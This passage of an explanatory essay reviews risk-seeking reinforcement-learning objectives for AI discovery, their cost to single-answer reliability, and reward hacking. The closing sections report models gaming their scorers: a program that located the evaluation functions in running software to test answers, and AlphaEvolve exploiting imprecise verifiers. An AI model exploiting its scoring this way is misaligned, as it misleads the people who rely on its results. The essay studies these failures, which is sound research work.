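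| MLA kernel on an MI300X chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,654 | – | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| Fishing-net contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Scheduling contest, millions (higher) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |
| Denoising cell data, PBMC set (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The method set six records in the table. It fell short of an earlier AI result on the second autocorrelation inequality and did no better than the top human on the MLA kernel. It matched the best known result on another problem, packing circles into a square.

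Some of the new records improve on the old ones much more than others. The Erdős problem involves splitting the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets and counting how often each difference occurs between a member of one set and a member of the other. The question is how small the largest count can be, relative to n. Earlier work by mathematicians and an AI system had placed the answer between 0.379005 and 0.380924, and the new bound closes about 2.5% of that gap. The untrained model also beat the old record, so this discovery did not depend on training.

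The team entered the fishing-net program after the contest had ended. It scored about 567,000 points and would have won by 65. The program was an improved version of one by an earlier AI agent, which would have come fifth.

The gain on the TriMul kernel was much larger. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and this one performs a step in AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. On the H100, the chip used to time kernels during training, TTT-Discover's best kernel ran 15% faster than the top human entry. On the older A100, which was not used for timing during training, it took less than half as long as the top human entry.

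Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the TriMul kernel to test which parts of their method mattered. They varied the objective and also switched off the reuse of earlier solutions, so every attempt started from scratch. The table gives the best running time in microseconds.

| Training | With reuse of earlier solutions | Without reuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |
| Expected reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
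| Entropic, constant β | 1,484 | not tested |
| Entropic, adaptive β | 1,203 | 5,274 |

Reuse made by far the largest difference. Without any training, it cut the best time from 5,352 to 2,061 microseconds. Adding training on expected reward saved only another 75 microseconds, while training on the adaptive entropic objective instead saved 858. Without reuse, the choice of objective hardly mattered. A single attempt from scratch probably can't reach a very fast kernel, so a risk-seeking objective had no outstanding attempts to reinforce.

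The choice of objective still determined whether a run beat the best human time of 1,371. In the table, only the adaptive entropic version with reuse did. The rule for choosing which solution to reuse mattered less. A cruder rule, which mostly picks the best solution so far and occasionally a random one, also beat the human time, at 1,329.

This is the most direct comparison of objectives in the study, but it covers only one kernel. Each figure is the best result from a single run, which depends partly on luck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also say that further tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

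### Escaping a safe but useless answer

In September 2026, Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested their TailRL objective by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite slow C++ programs to run faster. The reward is zero for a rewrite that gives wrong results and equals the speed-up for a correct one, so copying the original program is an obvious safe answer, with a reward of about 1.

Before training, 74.4% of the model's rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Even if the faster ones had averaged a fivefold speed-up, the average reward would have been only about 0.34. Copying was therefore a large and easy improvement for a method that maximises average reward.

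GRPO and RLOO, another common method based on expected reward, taught the model to copy the original programs. More than 98% of the model's programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts at each program ran at 0.98 times the original speed under GRPO and 0.96 times under RLOO. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, but single attempts were correct less often than with the other two methods.

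TailRL also reached a higher average reward (2.92) than the other two methods (just under 1), even though they were designed to raise average reward. Copying was therefore not the best policy under expected reward, but training with the other two methods got stuck on it. This supports the theoretical argument that objectives can share a best policy and still differ in whether training reaches it. All methods trained for the same number of steps, and TailRL was still improving when training stopped.

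To test when the objective makes a difference, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained models to find the shortest path through a maze, with partial credit for ending near the goal. They varied the earlier training so that the starting models found a shortest path between about 1% and 0.01% of the time. Models near the top of this range learned about equally well with TailRL, GRPO and RLOO. Near the bottom, GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably, while TailRL still worked. Like the results for the 12 formulas, this suggests that risk-seeking objectives help most when good results are rare but still occur.

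TailRL also made repeated attempts more productive. In a test where a model must click on the right part of a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO did about equally well with a single attempt. But a 3-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL needed only eight attempts per question to match the success rate of an RLOO model given 1,024, and a 7-billion-parameter model needed only four. These pass@k figures count a question as solved if any attempt is correct, so the benefit depends on having a verifier that can pick out the right click.

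### Methods from autumn 2026

Two methods published in October 2026 build on TTT-Discover. *CURIO* keeps the entropic objective and adds a curiosity bonus. A small network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change with each word it writes. The model usually gets the bonus when this prediction is poor and the model has chosen a word other than the most likely one. The bonus shrinks as training goes on.

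The experiments cover six mathematical problems and the cell-data task, with models of 8, 14 and 235 billion parameters and three runs for each result. On average, the bonus improved results on five of the six mathematical problems at every model size and left circle packing unchanged. The largest gain was on a problem about Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of +1s and −1s, where the 235-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.785 to 0.928. These gains suggest that the entropic objective did not explore enough on its own.

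Other gains are small enough to question. On the Erdős problem with the 8-billion-parameter model, the average improved from 0.380995 without the bonus to 0.380932 with it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had already reported 0.380932 for the same model without a bonus, so two teams using essentially the same method got results that differed by as much as the bonus's apparent effect. *CURIO* also chooses the size of the bonus separately for most problems, using results on those same problems, and acknowledges that differences in the averages don't establish statistical significance.

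*HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to organise the search instead of training the model that searches. The trained model writes a "harness" of instructions, software tools and settings, which a second, frozen model uses to look for solutions. The training program scores each harness by how much the search improved on the best solution so far, as a share of the remaining distance to a published reference result.

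The objective is only mildly risk-seeking. It gives 70% of the weight to the difference between a harness's reward and the average reward of the others, and 30% to a term that strongly favours the highest rewards. On circle packing, standard GRPO achieved 38% as much improvement as this objective, and leaving the harness-writing model untrained achieved 14%. On the Hadamard problem, the figures were 26% and 21%. Each figure comes from a single search. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from seeking risk, because the new objective drops a step in GRPO that can magnify small random differences between rewards.

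With a frozen 9-billion-parameter model, the learned harnesses beat an ordinary evolutionary search using the same model on all 11 problems in the main comparison. Ma and colleagues then gave harnesses to GPT-5.5 and continued the search, and the results matched or beat the best reported ones on 9 of 14 problems. Being able to reuse harnesses with another model is an advantage of keeping what the system has learned in a readable form outside the model. However, these discoveries also depended on a stronger model and extra searching, and the comparison does not separate their effects from those of the harness.

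Their comparison also raises doubts about whether discovery requires training. SimpleTES, a search method that does not train the model, beat TTT-Discover on six of the seven problems they share, and both used the same model, gpt-oss-120b. On the Erdős problem, for example, where lower is better, SimpleTES reached 0.380868, against 0.380876 for TTT-Discover.

Those searches may have used very different amounts of computing. *CURIO* compares the two methods with the same number of attempts, though on smaller models. With the 14-billion-parameter model, TTT-Discover did better on five of the six mathematical problems and on cell data. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it did better on all six, mostly by small margins, but worse on cell data. Risk-seeking training therefore seems to help when the number of attempts is fixed, but a well-designed search can achieve much of the same gain without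 changing the model.

The margins between methods can also depend on who measures them. TTT-Discover's best TriMul kernel ran in 1,161 microseconds on the competition's leaderboard, but Ma and colleagues measured TTT-Discover's kernel at 1,291 microseconds on the same type of chip. That difference is larger than many of the improvements these papers report.

### Scientists with permission to fail

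Research funders also have to decide how severely to punish failure. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two groups of life scientists. One was funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which tolerates early failure and gives long-term support. The other had won early-career prizes and held grants from the US National Institutes of Health, where reviews come sooner and proposals are more specific. Azoulay told MIT News that to branch out, researchers must believe that "short-term failure will not be punished".

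After statistical adjustment, HHMI funding was associated with 39% more publications overall and 96% more publications in the most-cited 1%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited paper from before the award. Azoulay and colleagues interpreted the increase in both hits and flops as a sign of riskier research.

The figures are better evidence of more hits than of greater risk. Total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, so flops made up about the same share of the papers as before. This comparison is rough because the estimates come from separate calculations, but it doesn't suggest that a typical paper had become more likely to fail. Projects that failed too badly to lead to a paper would not appear in the figures.

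The funding may not have caused the hits, according to a critique on the blog Nintil. The study compared 73 HHMI scientists with 393 others, but HHMI's judges look for people who have already had a big success of their own. Before the award, the HHMI group averaged 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison group. By the end of their careers, the ratio had risen 16%, to 2.65. Career totals include the earlier papers, so they understate any change, but the 96% still depends heavily on the statistical adjustment, which can only correct for differences that the researchers measured.

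Tolerance for failure was also only one of several features of the award that could have helped. HHMI pays about $1 million a year, lets scientists change direction, and renews more than 80% of its awards, so the typical investigator keeps the support for about 16 years.

Nintil also describes a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, who recommend the opposite approach. To find more breakthroughs, they suggest funding many projects and stopping those that don't show early promise. Nintil objects that the model treats the supply of projects as fixed, when scientists propose what they expect funders to support. If funders stop slow projects early, scientists will stop proposing them.

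Something similar happened to the model that Si and colleagues trained. It could make hundreds of proposals and discard the bad ones without loss, the situation that Vilkkumaa's model favours. But each failure scored zero in training, so the model learned to propose fewer ambitious ideas. Being able to discard failures without loss is therefore not enough, because how the training program scores them also determines which ideas the model produces next.

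### What counts as new

Azoulay and colleagues measured the novelty of scientists' work separately from its success. They checked whether the scientists' papers used newer keywords, whether those keywords changed after the award, and how wide a range of journals cited the work. On these measures, the HHMI scientists' research became more novel and more varied.

The AI experiments rarely make this distinction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues count any record score as a discovery, however familiar the idea behind it. After reviewing the winning kernel, the organisers of the TriMul competition said its strategy was similar to that of the best human entries, but better executed. The kernel combines more operations into single steps, so the chip spends less time moving data. The result on the first autocorrelation inequality is more plausibly new. An earlier AI system set the previous record by refining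 another system's solution, whereas TTT-Discover started from scratch and found a different one.

Si and colleagues did not assess how original their models' ideas were. However, they noticed that several closely resembled papers from the previous three months, which the models had no way to look up. This suggests that the models can produce ideas that researchers consider worth publishing, though others had published these first. *CURIO* reports that its programs are more varied, but its measure compares their length, number of lines and characters, which can differ between programs that use the same strategy.

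How much a better score is worth also depends on the field. In the mathematical problems, the score is itself the result. Davide Torlo, a mathematician who reviewed the new bounds, pointed out that anyone can confirm them by evaluating the functions the system found. Kernel users mostly want speed, but the competition's organisers warned that the winning kernel could cause errors in real use because it stores some numbers at lower precision, which the rules allow.

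In the cell-data task, the score only approximates what biologists want. Instruments that measure which genes a cell is using miss much of the activity, and denoising programs try to fill in the gaps. TTT-Discover started from MAGIC, a widely used denoising program, and raised its score from 0.64 to 0.71 on one dataset and 0.73 on another, neither of which it had used in training. Eric Sun, an MIT professor who reviewed the result, called the change simple and consistent with how MAGIC already works. He warned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights, and said researchers would have to compare the programs on biologically relevant tasks to find out.

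Few of the other experiments have had even this much outside scrutiny. Si and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas still work on larger models or other data. All 14 problems in *HarnessTTT* have numerical scores. TTT-Discover currently works only when the score can improve gradually, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the most important problems to tackle next are those with pass/fail answers or no reliable verifier.

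## What do they cost in everyday reliability?

Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is a fair measure of everyday reliability. Petersen and colleagues could accept a lower average reward in their search for formulas, but it matters in a model that stays in use. Barakat and colleagues point out that many services can't rely on repeated attempts, because extra attempts take time and money and some questions have no reliable verifier to pick out the right answer.

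Researchers disagree about how large the loss is, or whether there has to be one.

### Conflicting results

Walder and Karkhanis trained two models, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B, on maths, coding and the easier puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. They trained one version of each model for pass@1 and another for pass@8. The table gives success rates on new problems, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

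| Model and task | pass@1, trained for pass@1 | pass@1, trained for pass@8 | pass@16, trained for pass@1 | pass@16, trained for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, maths | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama, maths | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma, coding | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama, coding | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

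On maths and coding, training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8 points and raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. The version trained for pass@8 was already ahead when each model had two attempts, although Llama's lead was within the margin of error. The loss therefore affects people who get only one answer or cannot tell which of two answers is right.

On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles there was no trade-off. Ordinary training stalled at a success rate of 2% or 3%, so there was little reliability to lose, and training for pass@8 raised both measures many times over.

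An entropy bonus, which rewards varied output regardless of quality, was a worse trade-off than training for pass@8. On maths it lowered Gemma's pass@1 by 1.4 points, nearly as much as training for pass@8 did, but raised pass@16 by only 1.4 points. Walder and Karkhanis also trained a model for pass@8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to pass@1. It matched ordinary training on pass@1 and did better whenever it had more than one attempt.

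Jiang and colleagues report a gain in pass@k with little or no loss to begin with. Their method, RS-GRPO, replaces the weights in GRPO with those of the entropic objective, usually with β set to 2. They tested it on six sets of competition maths problems. The table shows average percentages across the six sets for five of their training runs.

| Model and training data | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, RS-GRPO | pass@32, GRPO | pass@32, RS-GRPO |
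|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 24.5 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 23.7 | 24.8 | 41.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

The averages hide some losses. Jiang and colleagues compared how often the 7-billion-parameter model solved each problem after the two kinds of training. With RS-GRPO, 8% of problems went from never solved to solved up to 40% of the time, and 3% went the other way. Another 3% went from always solved to sometimes missed, while only 1% went from sometimes missed to always solved. The gains on hard problems outweighed the losses on easy ones, so the average rose, but the model became less reliable for anyone who used it for easy problems.

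Jiang and colleagues also tested Walder and Karkhanis's method on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it did worse than GRPO on both measures, with a pass@1 of 16.7% and a pass@32 of 36.6%. They blame the way it weights attempts. Walder and Karkhanis's preferred version credits each attempt with the amount it adds to the best result of a group, which can be zero but never negative. Nothing directly discourages wrong answers, and the model's output soon narrowed to a few kinds. Two other pass@k methods in the same test lost much less pass@1, 0.5 and 1.0 points, and gained about 4 or 5 points of pass@32. Part of the disagreement is therefore about particular methods, and is weak evidence about risk-seeking objectives in general.

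Ordinary training with GRPO reduced the share of the competition problems that Llama 3.1-8B solved within 32 attempts from 27.9% to 21.0%.

### How hard problems crowd out easy ones

Training for pass@k and training for pass@1 push a model in the same direction on any one prompt, so Barakat and colleagues attribute the conflict between them to how training averages over many prompts.

Their explanation starts from the weight that pass@k gives to each prompt, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

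w = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

With k = 10, a hard prompt that the model solves 10% of the time gets a weight of 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9. An easy prompt that it solves 86% of the time gets a weight of 10 × 0.14⁹, or about 0.0000002. Ten attempts at the easy prompt almost certainly include a success already, so a better success rate would add almost nothing to pass@10. Under expected reward, both prompts have a weight of 1.

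This alone would only mean that the easy prompt has little effect on training. The model gets worse at the easy prompt only if the updates that improve its answer to the hard one also harm its answer to the easy one, which can happen because both answers depend on the same parameters. Barakat and colleagues call this negative interference. In their simplest example, the model can barely distinguish the two prompts, but their correct answers are opposite, so training it to answer the hard prompt correctly also makes it give that answer to the easy prompt.

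Suppose a training step raises the hard prompt's success rate from 10% to 20% and lowers the easy one's from 86% to 74%. Average pass@1 falls from 48% to 47%, but average pass@10 rises from about 83% to 95%, because at least one of ten attempts at the easy prompt still almost always succeeds. Training for pass@10 would therefore favour this step, while ordinary training would not.

To find out whether the two objectives conflict across a whole set of prompts, Barakat and colleagues give each prompt an agreement score, a. It is positive if improving that prompt also tends to raise average pass@1, and negative if it tends to lower it. They then prove that

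∇pass@k · ∇pass@1 = mean(w) × |∇pass@1|² + cov(w, a)

The left side is negative when a small step towards higher pass@k lowers pass@1. The first term on the right can't be negative, so a conflict requires a strongly negative covariance, meaning that improving the prompts with the largest weights hurts the rest. If the same updates help both hard and easy prompts, no value of k causes a conflict. If the harmful prompts are all harder than the others, a conflict must appear once k is large enough, though Barakat and colleagues say that prompts may not always separate this way.

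### Evidence from language models

Barakat and colleagues looked for the pattern in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using competition maths problems. For the larger model, they selected 86 problems that it rarely solved and 464 that it nearly always solved. The hard problems tended to have negative agreement scores and the easy ones positive scores. The average score was positive with equal weights but negative with pass@k weights, even though the easy problems outnumbered the hard ones by more than five to one. The result was the same for the smaller model, with only 29 hard problems and 627 easy ones.

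These tests are biased towards the theory, because they leave out all problems of medium difficulty and measure gradients in only one layer of the model. Full training runs are more convincing. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 five times, for 500 steps each, and tested it on 500 unseen problems. Pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7% while pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%. The gradients of the two measures pointed in slightly similar directions at the start, conflicted by step 125, and conflicted more strongly by the end.

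Those figures compare the trained model with its own starting point. The experiment had no matching run trained on expected reward, so it can't show how much ordinary training would have raised or lowered pass@1 on the same problems. The growing conflict between the gradients is still good evidence that training on pass@8 was the cause. Barakat and colleagues acknowledge that one small model, one subject and one value of k don't establish how common the effect is.

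In coding, 5.6% of problem pairs interfered at all for one model and test, and 23.3% did for another. Most of the strongest conflicts were between two problems that the model already solved most of the time. Pass@k gives both problems in such a pair very little weight, so these conflicts can't explain the trade-off. Interference is a general feature of training one model on many tasks, and it harms pass@1 in this way only when hard problems conflict with easy ones.

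The theory also suggests why RS-GRPO lost so little. With pass/fail rewards, differentiating the entropic objective gives each prompt the weight

w = (e^β − 1) / ( β(1 + p(e^β − 1)) )

The table applies this to the same two prompts.

| Objective | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.86 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | 1.95 | 0.49 | 4 |
| Entropic, β = 8 | 1.25 | 0.15 | 8.6 |
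| pass@10 | 3.87 | 0.0000002 | about 19 million |

However large β becomes, the ratio never exceeds 8.6, the ratio of the two success rates. The easy prompt therefore still has a meaningful influence on every update, and a step that badly hurt performance on it would no longer improve the objective overall. Jiang and colleagues similarly credit their results to a training signal that does not vanish on problems the model has nearly mastered.

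The starting points differed too. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began with a pass@1 of 6.7% on the competition problems, so it could improve at almost everything, and interference might only have slowed it down. Barakat and colleagues started with a model already trained to 70%. No one has run both objectives from the same well-trained starting point with enough variation in k and β to separate these explanations.

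### Does training for creativity make a model less precise?

Pass@k counts right answers. People also worry that a more exploratory model will produce strange or false answers, but the evidence on this is weaker, partly because few of the experiments use a risk-seeking objective.

In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The model sees target words and words to avoid, and has to give a one-word clue that links the targets. A second, frozen model then guesses the targets from the clue. The reward is the share of targets guessed correctly, minus penalties for wrong guesses. In other rounds, the trained model does the guessing.

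The 8-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, mostly by small amounts. Its score fell from 80% to 67% on a 2024 olympiad-level maths test and from 61% to 59% on graduate-level science questions. Smaller models showed roughly the opposite pattern. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on the same maths test rose from 43% to 57%, but its vocabulary halved in a task that involved listing unrelated words.

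The 13-point fall amounts to four more wrong answers, because the maths test has only 30 problems. The same model's score did not change on the following year's test. Its lower score on a puzzle that requires sorting 16 words into four groups is easier to explain. The trained model reasoned for much longer and used a word in more than one group 17 times, up from 7 before training. When the researchers switched off the extended reasoning, the two versions did equally well.

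Deshpande and colleagues sensibly advise against using their models for medical advice, legal reasoning or scientific fact-checking. However, their training maximised average reward, so these losses are not evidence about objectives that favour the upper tail. They also did no comparison run to separate the effect of the word game from that of reinforcement learning in general.

A common argument runs the other way and says that training for correctness destroys creative variety. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning–Creativity Trade-off*, work out how this could happen to a model that knows several correct ways to solve a problem. The answer depends on the training method:

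- With STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, whichever correct approach is slightly more common grows faster, until it is the only one left.
- With GRPO, correct approaches grow at the same rate, so their proportions should hold steady. But each batch is a small sample. If two equally common approaches happen to appear six times and twice in a batch, training shifts towards the more frequent one, and the next batch starts from there. Over many batches, chance alone can eliminate an approach, much as a rare gene can disappear from a small population.
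- With DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the correct approaches drift towards equal probability. This preserves variety of a kind, but the method does not distinguish a new idea from a rewording of an old one.

The result for GRPO differs from the theory of Sinha and colleagues, in which a more common outcome becomes still more common even without random variation. They assume that training reinforces most strongly whatever the model already does most, whereas Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume that the probabilities of equally good answers grow by the same proportion. Both theories predict narrowing in practice, but neither shows that every correctness-based method must cause it. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar explicitly limit their theorem to these three methods.

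Their equations also show that restoring variety indiscriminately can make a model less reliable, because an entropy bonus preserves wrong answers too. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and there are 1,000 possible wrong answers for every right one. With a bonus of strength 0.1, the model is right about 96% of the time. At 0.2, it is right only about 13% of the time, because each wrong answer is still rare but together they are much more likely than the right ones. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar therefore propose rewarding variety only among answers that a verifier has confirmed.

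### Turning up the temperature

Temperature is a setting that makes a trained model's output more random without further training. To pick each word, the program raises the model's probability for every candidate to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature above 1, unlikely words become more common.

People often call temperature the creativity setting. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, tested this on stories and found that higher temperature correlated weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, sums up the research by saying that temperature adds incoherence faster than it adds novelty. The correlations make this plausible but can't quite establish it, since they measure how consistently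 two things change together, not how much one changes with the other.

Suppose the obvious next word has a probability of 90%, a fresh but sensible one 9%, and a nonsensical one 1%. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become about 70%, 22% and 7%. The fresh word is now about two and a half times as likely as before, and the nonsensical one more than seven times as likely. Raising the temperature boosts the rarest words by the largest factor, regardless of why they are rare. A risk-seeking objective at least uses the reward to distinguish rare successes from rare failures.

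Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, arguing that whatever makes creative output possible necessarily makes false statements more likely. They cite the work on temperature in support, but Peeperkorn and colleagues measured whether stories were coherent, and an incoherent story is a different failure from a confident falsehood. A model can also write an inventive story and then decline to invent a date. Whether it declines depends largely on what its training rewards.

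### When guessing pays

A model can become a habitual guesser even without a risk-seeking objective. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Mohsin and colleagues name several well-known science and mathematics tests that are scored this way. If a model's answer has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model gets the highest average score by never abstaining.

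*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and set the penalty for errors to match it. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If c is the chance of being right, answering is worth

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. With a threshold of 75%, a guess at 20% confidence is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2 points, so the model does better to abstain.

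*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds the same idea into training without fixing a threshold. The model states a confidence p with every answer, and anyone using it can disregard answers below their own threshold. In one version the reward is

v − (p − v)²

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, and the same answer given with 20% confidence loses only 0.04. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

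Both schemes assume that training maximises the average score, so a risk-seeking objective would weaken them. Suppose the threshold is 75%, so that an error loses 3 points, and a model gives varying answers to the same question, a fraction c of which are right. Under expected reward, answering beats abstaining only if c is above 75%. Under best-of-ten, answering beats abstaining if the chance that at least one of the ten answers is right is above 75%, which happens once c reaches about 13%. Under the entropic objective with a β of 2, the break-even point is about 14%. Getting a risk-seeking model to abstain as readily as an ordinary one would therefore require a much larger penalty for errors. This follows from the formulas, and none of the experiments described here has tested it.

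## When does the search for a top score find a flaw in the scoring?

A high score is useful only if it comes from a good attempt. Sometimes it comes from a mistake in the verifier, such as tests that a broken program can pass. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model gains reward in a way its designers did not intend. Any training that raises a score can lead to reward hacking, but there are good reasons to expect more of it from methods that concentrate on the highest scores.

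### Why the top score is the least reliable

Suppose that 100 attempts all deserve a score of 50, but the verifier's scores vary randomly around that value with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 75 on average. The verifier is unbiased, and the extra 25 points come from picking the attempt with the largest error in its favour. Decision theorists call this effect the optimiser's curse.

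Attempts usually differ in quality too. If quality and error both follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 10, the highest-scoring of 100 attempts scores about 85, but its true quality is about 68. Choosing the top score still helps, but half of the apparent gain is error.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the broader observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. The problem is worst at extreme scores. A rare scoring error hardly affects the average of many attempts, but if it inflates one attempt's score enough, that attempt ranks first.

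The damage depends on how often very large errors occur, which is called the thickness of the error's tail. A normal curve has a thin tail, so in the example above quality accounts for half of the gain, however many attempts the model makes. The example can be extended with a flaw that gives 200 undeserved points to one attempt in 1,000. The table shows the average true quality of the top-scoring attempt.

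| Number of attempts | Without the flaw | With the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 61 |
| 100 | 68 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 73 | 60 |

With the flaw in the scoring, a search of 1,000 attempts gives a worse result than a search of 100, because it is more likely to include an attempt that the scoring overrates. Any such attempt gets the top score, but its quality is usually ordinary.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Kwa and colleagues, which found that a KL penalty does not fix heavy-tailed errors. Making a very rare attempt slightly more common adds little KL divergence, but it still raises the average reward a lot if the error is large enough.

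*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a case in which most of the top scores came from programs that exploited the scoring. Gemini 3.5 Flash had to write a scheduling algorithm for cloud computing. The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, while the exploits typically scored above 0.015. One program searched the running software for the evaluation functions, then used them to test several answers and submit the best. The researchers discarded everything above 0.015, which removed most of the exploits but would also have removed any genuine program that scored that high.

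### How much weight a flawed attempt gets

Suppose one attempt in 100 scores 1.0 because of a flaw in the scoring, while the rest legitimately score 0.5. If training weights attempts by their reward, the attempt that hit the flaw gets about 2% of the total weight. Under the entropic objective with a β of 10, it gets 148 times the weight of a legitimate attempt, or about 60% of the total. If 100 attempts are sampled at random, the top score comes from the flaw about 63% of the time.

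These shares leave out the baseline. Training on expected reward subtracts the mean, 0.505, which gives the flawed attempt a weight of 0.495 and each honest one −0.005. The flawed attempt is therefore the only one that becomes more likely under either objective. The entropic objective initially raises its probability about 12 times as fast (including the factor 1/β), but with enough training, both objectives produce a model that exploits the flaw every time.

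The entropic and average-reward objectives can push in opposite directions when the model still has easier ways to improve. In the earlier example with useless, decent and excellent responses, only the entropic objective made the rare excellent response more common at first. The arithmetic is the same if the "excellent" response is really an exploit, so the weakness that makes average-reward training bad at picking up rare successes can also make it slow to pick up rare exploits.

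Exploiting some scoring flaws earns only a middling score. In the C++ experiment by Ramasubramanian and colleagues, the average-reward methods got stuck on copying the original program, while the risk-seeking method escaped. Risk-seeking objectives should therefore make a model more likely to exploit a flaw that scores higher than honest work, but they can help it abandon one that scores lower.

Discovery methods are also more likely to find a flaw in the scoring because they make so many attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 hits a flaw, a run of 25,600 attempts, like those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, has a 92% chance of hitting one at least once. Because their method reuses high-scoring solutions, later attempts would probably start from the solution that exploited the flaw.

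### What AlphaEvolve found in 67 problems

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) documents many such flaws, found while testing Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs that search for a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points. An evaluator scores the best object each program finds, and the model then modifies some of the higher-scoring programs. The model's parameters do not change, so there is no training objective, but the selection favours the upper tail of scores much as a risk-seeking objective does.

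AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of the problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). For example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. It also placed 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle, up from 110. Google DeepMind (2026) reported further records in May, including better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which concern patterns that large networks can't avoid.

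In the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025), Terence Tao wrote that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the verification code. One problem, posed by Paul Erdős, is whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equally far away. The first verifier treated distances as equal if they matched to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the verifier counted their distances as equal.

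The team rescaled every polygon to the same width and divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so crowding the points together no longer improved the score. Without this change, the exploit would have looked like a solution to an open problem. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others equidistant from it, but none in which every vertex has four.

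Another problem is to find the largest sofa that can get around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve describes the sofa's path as a series of positions, and a verifier that checks only those positions would miss the sofa passing through a wall on the way from one to the next. The team wrote a verifier that counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor at all times. With it, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the known best sofa. In a three-dimensional version, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

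In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the verifier estimated the function's integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score because the estimates were wrong. The team never reran the problem, but said they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width.

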